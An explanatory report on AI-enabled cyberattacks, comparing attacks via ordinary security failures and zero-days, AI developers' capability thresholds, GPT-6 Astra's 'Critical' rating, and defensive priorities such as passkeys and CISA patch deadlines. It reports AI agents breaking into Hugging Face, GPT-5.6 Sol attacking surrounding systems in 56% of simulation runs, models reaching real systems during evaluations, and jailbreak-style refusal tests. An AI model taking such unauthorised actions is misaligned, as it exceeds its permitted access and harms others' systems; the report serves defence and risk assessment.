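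WannaCry, a self-spreading piece of ransomware, exploited a flaw in Windows in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft had released a patch. It disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The Department of Health and Social Care later estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems. The NHS was one of many victims in about 150 countries.

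The MOVEit attack of 2023 is the clearest example of a zero-day attack. A criminal group called Cl0p used an unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from its users before the maker released a patch on 31 May. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and about 96 million people affected. Many of those organisations had never used MOVEit but had given data to a supplier that did. There is no official estimate of the total loss.

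| Attack | First step | Route | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Password for an old account | Commodity | Major fuel pipeline shut for about five days |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen credentials | Commodity | $3.1 billion for the owner; data on about 190 million people |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Flaw with a patch available | Commodity | £92 million for the NHS in England alone |
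| MOVEit, 2023 | Zero-day | Novel | More than 2,700 organisations; data on about 96 million people |

Cl0p used the MOVEit zero-day to steal files from far more organisations than attackers reached with either stolen password, but it mostly left its victims' systems running. The break-in at Change Healthcare, which used a stolen password, exposed the data of about twice as many people as all the MOVEit thefts together and stopped a service that hospitals needed every day. An attack can become a national problem by hitting thousands of organisations or by hitting one that thousands depend on. A stolen password may be enough for the second kind of attack.

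WannaCry shows that an attack through a known flaw can also hit many organisations at once. Breaches by a worm are much less independent than the misconfigurations in the invented example, because every infected machine attacks others. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it a month before the attack. WannaCry belongs to the commodity route because its victims could have installed a patch, but it depended on original research.

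NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, fits neither route because it combined an unusual method of entry with ordinary security failures. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian tax software. The malware then spread inside companies using a leaked exploit and passwords it found on infected machines. Missing patches and exposed passwords helped turn the attack into a worldwide disaster, with damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion.

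These attacks are famous because they were so harmful, so they can't show how often each route leads to disaster. They do show that attackers who get in through ordinary security failures can cause exceptionally large losses.

Disasters may also account for less of the total harm than their fame suggests. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from its attack in 2025, little more than 1% of that amount. This figure excludes its suppliers' losses, and the NCSC says the attack contributed to slow UK growth, of only 0.1%, in the third quarter of 2025. Still, most of the yearly loss must come from other incidents.

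### How AI developers define a catastrophe

AI developers set their thresholds for dangerous cyber capability mostly around the worst case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. No publicly known cyberattack has come close to either threshold. Damage of $200 billion would be about 20 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya, or about 65 times what UnitedHealth lost to a cyberattack in 2024.

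The framework has two levels for cyber capability. A model is rated "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It could do so by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers can use in practice. OpenAI worries that such a model would lead to many more attacks of the kinds that already happen.

A model reaches "Critical" if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out entirely new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The fear is that one person or group could then cause a catastrophe alone, for instance by breaking into military or industrial systems.

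Google DeepMind drew its lines differently in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024:

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practical flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Break into many hardened systems through new flaws, or attack hardened targets with new strategies |
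| Google DeepMind, autonomy level | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security |
| Google DeepMind, enablement level | Let an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure |

Google DeepMind's autonomy level covered the commodity route directly, because an organisation with limited security usually has a weakness that needs no new exploit. A model that could break into thousands of companies like Tarnbrook, the invented haulage firm, but not into reasonably hardened ones might have crossed this threshold without reaching OpenAI's "High". By September 2025, Google had replaced both levels with a single one, for models whose help with high-impact attacks would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The new definition doesn't depend on the victims' defences, but it leaves more to Google's judgement.

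OpenAI says it focuses on new kinds of attack because they "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce". Unpredictability is a good reason, since nobody can patch an unknown flaw. Scarcity is a weaker one because, although defenders have little practice with rare attacks, rarity also lowers the expected harm. Models that find zero-days easily would also make such attacks less rare.

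### Why Astra is rated "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the "Critical" rating on benchmarks and expert-led tests.

The most informative tests used real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools. They supervised it but offered no ideas. Astra, which could run up to 64 sub-agents, had an exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Its attack on a hardened operating system took 12 hours.

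The benchmark results are less convincing by themselves. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may partly reflect memory, because the benchmark uses published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

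The strongest evidence against the rating comes from the outside tester Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The disagreement may result from different definitions of "hardened", or from differences in the time and tools each tester allowed. Two successes are also limited evidence for a claim about "many" critical systems, and the framework doesn't define "many". A cautious company might reasonably give the higher rating anyway, because a rating that is too low could do much more harm than one that is too high.

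OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also rates GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Two weeks later, the two Astra models' success on the hardened Zero Energy range gave good independent support for the part of the definition about new strategies.

The rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, and most users don't get that access. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. In tests using requests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra did not refuse about one request in 12, but an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring.

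A model might also cause a catastrophe without a malicious user. OpenAI lists unauthorised actions by the model as another source of severe harm. OpenAI had not yet rated any model "Critical" when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI later built a simulation based on that incident and ran it without its usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, was apparently safer in this respect, at least in a simulation that resembled a known failure.

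### Harm below the thresholds

Capability thresholds can miss the harm from weaker models that many people use at once. The attackers who ran ARTEX in the autumn of 2026 mostly used cheap Chinese models, which were far less capable than Astra. An OpenAI rating doesn't bind other companies or remove models that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's framework covers growth in ordinary attacks, which is the main concern at its "High" level. But it tracks a type of capability only if the harm could be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Losses that build up across thousands of small victims fit these criteria poorly. Cyberattacks cost British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). At that rate, Britain alone would lose $200 billion in about ten years, even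 if no single event met OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If cheap agents raised the British total by a fifth, the extra $4 billion a year would be more than UnitedHealth lost in 2024.

Companies also usually assess one model at a time, with particular tools. On the university network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high with the ARTEMIS framework as with a simpler one, so another group's software can make a model more dangerous after its developer has tested it. Developers can allow for this by testing with the best tools available, but they can't test with frameworks released later.

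In the developers' defence, a threshold that covered every model useful for ordinary attacks would cover nearly all good programming models, and special safeguards for all of them would burden many honest users. OpenAI also says it has protections against harms below its threshold for severe harm. Reserving the strictest measures for the most capable models is reasonable, as long as governments and companies don't treat "below Critical" as meaning "safe".

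### The forecast for critical infrastructure

Britain's NCSC considers it "highly likely" that the country's critical infrastructure will face a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). On the agency's standard probability scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%.

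The forecast is less specific than the headlines suggest. It doesn't predict how much damage the attack will do, so an attack that a power company's staff stopped within minutes would still fulfil it. It also doesn't predict that AI will run the whole attack. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI mostly to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and in greater numbers. According to ABC News, the agency considers this more likely than attackers using AI to find entirely new flaws.

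Horne's June forecast of large-scale attacks on old technology concerned the commodity route, since it was about known flaws. It was the less confident of the two forecasts. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of his speech by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the NCSC's judgement as "likely", which means roughly 55–75% on the same scale.

The agency's figures on past incidents support its emphasis on familiar methods. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of remote services or public-facing applications. But the figures don't separate ordinary security failures from novel exploits, since attackers could have used either known flaws or zero-days in the applications.

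Horne is especially concerned about computers that control physical processes, such as electricity switching, dams and refrigeration. He pointed to recent attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets as a sign of how easily attackers can disrupt civilian life. A more serious attempted attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Britain and the EU blame Russia's security service, the FSB, for that attempt.

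The attackers in Poland relied heavily on ordinary weaknesses. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, found that the attackers had reached wind and solar farms through internet-facing devices that allowed remote logins without multifactor authentication. Some of the control equipment still had default passwords. Even a state intelligence service, with far more resources than a criminal gang, therefore had little need for a zero-day at these sites.

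### Strong and weak targets

An attacker needs a novel exploit only when the target has no ordinary security failure to use. A Scottish island council, Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, lost its systems to ransomware in November 2023. O'Sullivan reports that auditors had identified many of the exploited weaknesses in 2021–22, but that the council had never fixed them. The attackers did not need an agent with Astra's abilities.

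A weak agent gains very little from extra attempts against a target with no leaked passwords, missing patches or exposed systems. The only way in may be a new flaw or an unsuspected path. The strongest argument for treating zero-days as the worst danger is that the most valuable targets, such as military networks and central payment systems, ought to be the best defended. A model that could break into many of them would remove the protection that money and care had previously given them.

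How much this matters depends on how many important organisations are well defended. CISA's testers eventually took control of the central account system at both a government organisation and a water utility, and found default passwords in the process. Horne says that many significant incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place". Attackers can probably still use ordinary security failures to break into many operators of essential services.

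The attacker's aim also matters. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout anywhere in a country can pick its weakest electricity company, but blacking out the capital requires defeating one particular company. RUSI reports that about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 were probably linked to states. States are more likely than criminals to insist on a particular target, so zero-days could matter more for infrastructure than they do in general breach statistics.

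A well-defended organisation may also depend on a supplier that attackers can break into more easily, as the ConnectWise attack showed. A bank that closes every ordinary way into its own network can still lose a day's payments because a supplier overlooked an access key.

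## What should defenders do first?

Most organisations should first take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, then protect the logins and keys for the rest. These two measures could have prevented most of the AI-agent attacks whose methods are public. Taking a system off the internet also protects it against undiscovered flaws, because outsiders can't reach it to exploit them.

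### Ten measures and what they block

In the table, "limits damage" means that a measure doesn't keep intruders out but reduces what they can do once inside.

| Measure | Commodity route | Novel route | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing internet exposure | Blocks many attacks | Blocks many attacks | Individual cases |
| Phishing-resistant login | Blocks stolen passwords | Slows intruders once inside | Large studies |
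| Least privilege | Limits damage | Limits damage | Cases and authorised tests |
| Replacing permanent keys | Blocks old leaked keys | Slows intruders once inside | Individual cases |
| Faster patching | Blocks known flaws | No effect until a patch exists | Breach data |
| Network segmentation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Cases and authorised tests |
| Automatic containment | Limits damage | Limits damage | Tests of quick human teams |
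| AI-assisted code auditing | Little effect until owners install the fixes | Removes flaws before attackers find them | Counts of fixed flaws |
| Memory-safe software | Fewer patches in later years | Prevents one large class of flaw | Several years of Android data |
| Limits on access to models | Little effect | May delay attacks by months | Comparisons of models |

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, recommends "defensive minimalism", which means keeping only what people need for their jobs within attackers' reach (Zorz 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). He argues that agents make it practical to study even a small company's forgotten web addresses and old code.

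Some systems have to stay reachable from the internet, such as the customer website of Tarnbrook, the invented haulage company. Others can move behind a VPN, a gateway that lets staff into the internal network. If Tarnbrook moves 40 services behind one VPN, it has to patch one exposed system urgently instead of 40. But a zero-day in the VPN would then let an intruder reach all 40, so each service still needs its own login.

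The evidence is strongest for securing logins. A *phishing-resistant* login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only with the genuine website, so a fake site can't collect anything useful. Google reported in 2019 that security keys blocked all the automated, bulk phishing and targeted attacks in its study, while text-message codes blocked 76% of the targeted ones. Meyer and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that any second factor reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft's business accounts by about 99%.

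People who choose to switch on a second factor may be more careful in other ways, which would inflate the 99% estimate. Google largely avoided this problem in 2021, when it switched on a second login step for more than 150 million users who hadn't asked for it. Account compromises among these users fell by half, which is much less than 99% but still a large effect for a change to a default setting.

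Programs also log in to other programs, and they can't tap a security key. They often use permanent keys, which work until somebody cancels them. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, reported in 2025 that 70% of the secrets it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. The FBI wants companies to replace permanent machine credentials, according to Constantin. The usual replacement is a temporary credential that expires within minutes or hours. If Barracuda's former contractor had used one, an intruder would have found nothing useful. But an intruder who controls the machine that requests the credentials can still get new ones.

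*Least privilege* means giving each account only the access it needs, and *segmentation* means putting barriers between parts of a network. CISA advises organisations to apply least privilege to staff, to the accounts that programs use, and to devices that face the public. At Tarnbrook, either measure would have kept the attacker from getting from the label-printing account to the finance server. The average harm these measures prevent is hard to estimate, because few companies would leave half of their network without them for comparison.

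The last three measures are mostly up to software makers and AI developers. AI audits clearly find flaws. Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, Martin reported. But that count doesn't show that break-ins have become rarer.

*Memory-safe* programming languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages, without rewriting most of the old code, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The previously unknown flaw that GPT-6 Astra found in a database was a memory error, so a memory-safe language might have prevented it. Such a language would not have stopped the flaw in MONAI Label, which let outsiders reach files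 they should not have been able to, or the router misconfiguration in the Zero Energy test.

### CISA's rules for ranking patches

Software makers now release more patches than many organisations can install quickly, so someone has to decide which can wait. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. It is meant to get high-risk flaws fixed faster while "deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities" (CISA, 2026).

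The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities? Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet? Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit? Does the exploit give total control, or only partial? The full set of answers, from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, fits into eight rows:

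| On the internet? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
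| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Better AI agents should shorten these deadlines even if CISA never changes the rules. Suppose an exposed server has a flaw that gives total control but isn't in the catalogue. The agency has 14 days to fix it if only a skilled person can exploit it, but three days once an AI agent can exploit it reliably.

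Taking a system off the internet can extend the deadline for fixing a flaw. If attackers can automate an attack that gives them total control, but the flaw isn't yet in the catalogue, moving the system inside the network extends the deadline from three days to 60. Once the flaw is in the catalogue, moving the system gains no time, which makes sense because an intruder already inside the network could exploit the flaw.

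The rules could also help with the backlog. In an earlier example, Tarnbrook could install 40 patches a month but received 60. If 25 of those could wait for the next major upgrade, it could install the remaining 35.

An agency's judgement about whether an attack is automatable can determine whether it patches in time. Attackers took over 25 servers through the PHP flaws on 25 October, four days after the emergency patches and a day before CISA added the flaws to its catalogue. Under these rules, counted from the day of the patches, an agency's deadline would have been 24 October if it considered the attack automatable and 4 November if it didn't. Experts disagreed at the time about how reliable the exploits were.

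The law firm Wiley Rein raises this problem in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), noting that the necessary information may be incomplete or hard to verify. The firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objects that the directive doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them, but this is only partly right, because the most dangerous unlisted flaws also have a three-day deadline, though without the check for intruders. The firm's other objection, that a deadline for installing patches does nothing about flaws that have no patch, is harder to answer.

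The check for intruders matters because a patch doesn't remove anyone who got in before it was installed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended timetable. An agency should work out whether it is affected within two hours of the flaw being listed, collect evidence before patching, and finish a report within 72 hours. Patching first could destroy traces of an intruder. Tarnbrook has no specialists who could follow that timetable, but it could use the eight rows above instead.

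Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines, so their effect is still unknown. Agencies had to report their progress under the directive's predecessor but faced no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Even so, CISA reported in 2023 that agencies repaired listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Agencies might have repaired some of the listed flaws faster even without deadlines, because those flaws were more dangerous.

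### Containment without waiting for a person

The FBI wants basic containment to start automatically when agents attack. According to Constantin, this means cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems at once, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. In its alert, CISA more cautiously advises organisations to decide in advance who may carry out approved and tested containment measures, so a person still starts them.

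The case for automation is that people decide slowly. Zorz reports Roth as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down an important system can take an hour. Even the water utility's quick security team took up to 20 minutes to isolate a machine, while the agents that attacked the two East Asian universities needed about 11 minutes to break in.

Automatic systems also make mistakes, and the cost depends on what they shut down. Suppose Tarnbrook's system wrongly isolates 50 laptops a year, at £100 each in lost work. If a serious break-in costs £200,000, preventing one every 40 years would cover the £5,000 annual cost of those mistakes. But wrongly isolating the dispatch server 20 times a year, at £10,000 each time, would cost £200,000, as much as a serious break-in. Tarnbrook should therefore automate containment for laptops and ordinary accounts, but have someone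 on call for the dispatch server. Operators of power stations and hospitals need to be more careful, since isolating the wrong machine could endanger people.

An attacker may even trigger containment on purpose. The group that later attacked ConnectWise caused many accounts to lock while it was guessing passwords, and a stricter automatic response would have locked out more staff. Limiting the number of attempts is less disruptive. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the NCSC recommends such limits for accounts, login sessions and the tokens that programs use.

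For payments, the FBI recommends approval by a person instead of automation. This is consistent with automatic containment, because Tarnbrook can reconnect a laptop within minutes but may never recover money sent to a thief.

Blocking known attackers' internet addresses helps much less. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists 102 addresses linked to recent attacks, but cloud providers reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent company in December. Otto reported in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (2026) that the bureau has started a 90-day campaign called Countershift to help organisations defend themselves against these attacks.

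The NCSC would eventually like defenders to use agents too. Its vision, as Futurescot describes it, includes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks. Red agents are probably closer to being useful, since a person can check their findings before anyone changes the network. Martin reported that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. One mistake by a blue agent can cause an outage, whereas an attacker loses little even if its agent makes thousands of mistakes.

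### What changed in the NCSC's advice within a week

On 24 November, the NCSC advised organisations to fix the weaknesses that agents were already exploiting. According to Faisal, these were mainly keys left in published code, insecure settings in the files that set up cloud systems, default or missing passwords, and weaknesses in the interfaces between programs.

On 1 December, it published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two OpenAI models had broken into the hardened Zero Energy network. KBY Technologies reports that the agency set three priorities, in order: the systems connected directly to the internet, then old systems, then the rest of the network. It made three notable changes:

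- Organisations should patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.
- They should replace or remove any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that somebody may already have broken into it.
- They should redo any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because a risk they accepted then may no longer be acceptable.

Patching within hours is extremely demanding. The median repair time for flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is 43 days, and even CISA gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous ones. Fast updates can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An organisation can realistically patch within hours only if it has few exposed systems and has practised undoing a bad update. This is another reason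 to reduce exposure first.

The recommended measures hardly changed. The NCSC still recommended passkeys, tested backups and the removal of unsupported software. Its earlier list of five urgent steps, given in the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, was similar: reducing exposure, patching faster, dealing with old technology, controlling access and preparing for incidents. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that CISA also thinks agents make the usual protections more urgent but don't change them.

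The agency also warned against reading the test results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards.

### Basic hygiene or preparation for unknown flaws?

One reason to start with basic hygiene (keeping passwords, settings and patches in order) is that AI agents often exploit ordinary security failures. Four of the five publicly described attacks by AI agents where the route is reasonably clear involved such failures. Martin reported in September 2026 that stronger models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A company that leaves a working key in public code gains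 little from expensive protection against zero-days.

Basic security also protects against human attackers. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of this difference probably comes from the kind of company that applies, but even a much smaller effect would justify the modest cost.

Defenders have reason to prepare for unknown flaws because good security hygiene can't stop every attack. A company can install every patch the day it is released and still be breached through a zero-day, as MOVEit's customers were in 2023. The Zero Energy range had some gaps, but specialists had built it with more care than most companies can manage, and two models still got through.

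Preparation also takes a long time. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects freely available models to reach a similar level during 2027. An organisation can switch on passkeys within weeks, but dividing up an old network or replacing control equipment can take years. An organisation that waits until criminals routinely use new flaws will start too late.

Most organisations can defend against ordinary security failures and novel exploits with many of the same measures. Reducing exposure, least privilege, segmentation, fast containment and tested backups all help whether the intruder came in with an old password or a new exploit. Passkeys and temporary credentials help too, because many intruders who enter through a flaw go on to use stolen credentials. Of the table's measures for owners, only faster patching does nothing against a zero-day, though it does shorten the time other attackers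 have to use the flaw once it is disclosed.

Defenders who are short of money still have to choose what to fund. Tarnbrook should spend almost all of its budget on hygiene and backups, because attackers still have easy ways in. The operator of a national payment system has presumably closed most of those already and faces attackers who want that particular target. It should assume that somebody will get in, and spend much more on keeping payments running when that happens.

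### Can limits on AI models help?

Restricting access to the best models does little to stop attacks that exploit ordinary security failures, because weaker models can also try a leaked password. An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another that works nearly as well. Most ARTEX attackers already use cheap Chinese models, and no company can recall a downloaded model. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models.

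Limits matter more when an attack needs a new exploit, because models differ much more on such attacks, as the ExploitGym results showed in May 2026.

The advantage is temporary. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's reporting suggests that open models are four to six months behind the best ones. That is about three or four times the median repair time for KEV flaws, so many organisations could install patches before similar models become freely available. But software makers have to find and fix the flaws first, which is the purpose of programmes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. If organisations haven't installed the patches when those open models are released, attackers will be able to exploit the published flaws with better tools.

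Restricting access to the best models also keeps out honest people. A volunteer who maintains a small program may be unable to check it with the best model, while a state intelligence service may have a model of its own. Giving vetted defenders access reduces this problem, but extending that access to thousands of small projects takes time. Restrictions also can't prevent every new exploit. Agents had already found and used a zero-day against the two universities in September.

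AI developers should restrict their models' most dangerous abilities for a while and give defenders access first. A bank shouldn't count on those restrictions when it plans its security for 2028.

### Why basic measures go undone

Another list of basic measures probably won't change much by itself, because security agencies have given much of this advice for decades and many organisations still don't follow it. Tenable notes that, in Verizon's data, organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, although CISA had been publishing the catalogue since 2021.

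Some organisations have never heard the advice. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024*, 12% of businesses were aware of Cyber Essentials, and 3% said they followed it. Others know what is wrong, like the Scottish island council that never fixed the weaknesses its auditors had identified.

Ignoring security advice may have been reasonable for many people. Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users reject it because it takes definite effort for an uncertain benefit. Horne's complaint about "tech on the cheap" describes companies making the same choice. Cheap AI agents make that choice harder to justify, but managers who got away with neglect for twenty years may not believe this until they or a competitor are attacked.

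A company that bears only part of the loss from an attack tends to spend too little on preventing it, and often other organisations suffer more than the company does. Hospitals and doctors went unpaid after the attack on Change Healthcare, but they could not have required the company to add a second login factor to its portal.

Basic measures also become difficult in a large organisation. A company with 5,000 machines that patches 99% of them on time still has 50 unpatched. These are often the hardest, because they run old programs that nobody dares to change or belong to a department that won't accept an interruption. Chismon began his argument about AI and defence with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An agent can write a patch, but it can't persuade the head of dispatch to halt deliveries for an afternoon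 so that the patch can be installed.

Making the safe choice automatic or compulsory seems to work better than advice. Google halved account compromises among 150 million people without persuading any of them to change a setting. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices, so buyers of new devices no longer have to know about the problem. Deadlines also seem to have helped US agencies, even without penalties.

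### Who has to act?

Small organisations should do as little of the work as possible themselves. Tarnbrook can turn on automatic updates, require passkeys, close unused accounts and move its email and files to a provider with its own security team. It then depends on that provider, so it needs a backup the provider can't delete and should ask what access the provider has.

Operators of critical infrastructure have to do more, because other people depend on them and their control equipment may be impossible to patch quickly. They should separate that equipment from office computers and practise running without the network. The NCSC wants them to use the help available and invest much more, according to *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026). CISA can't order private American operators to follow its patching deadlines. One of its officials told AFCEA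 that its authority covers only federal civilian agencies, though it encourages everyone else to adopt the same practice.

Software makers can do the most about unknown flaws, since one repair can protect every customer who installs it. They can use AI to search their code for flaws, write new code in memory-safe languages, and ship products with no default password and two-factor login already on. They should also make updates easy to install and undo, because customers will put off a fix that stops their business for an afternoon.

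Governments can change who pays for neglected security by refusing to buy insecure products, setting patching deadlines for essential services, and funding the maintenance of widely used open-source programs that few users pay for. They also own many old systems, so a government that wants private companies to patch within hours could start by publishing how long its own departments take.
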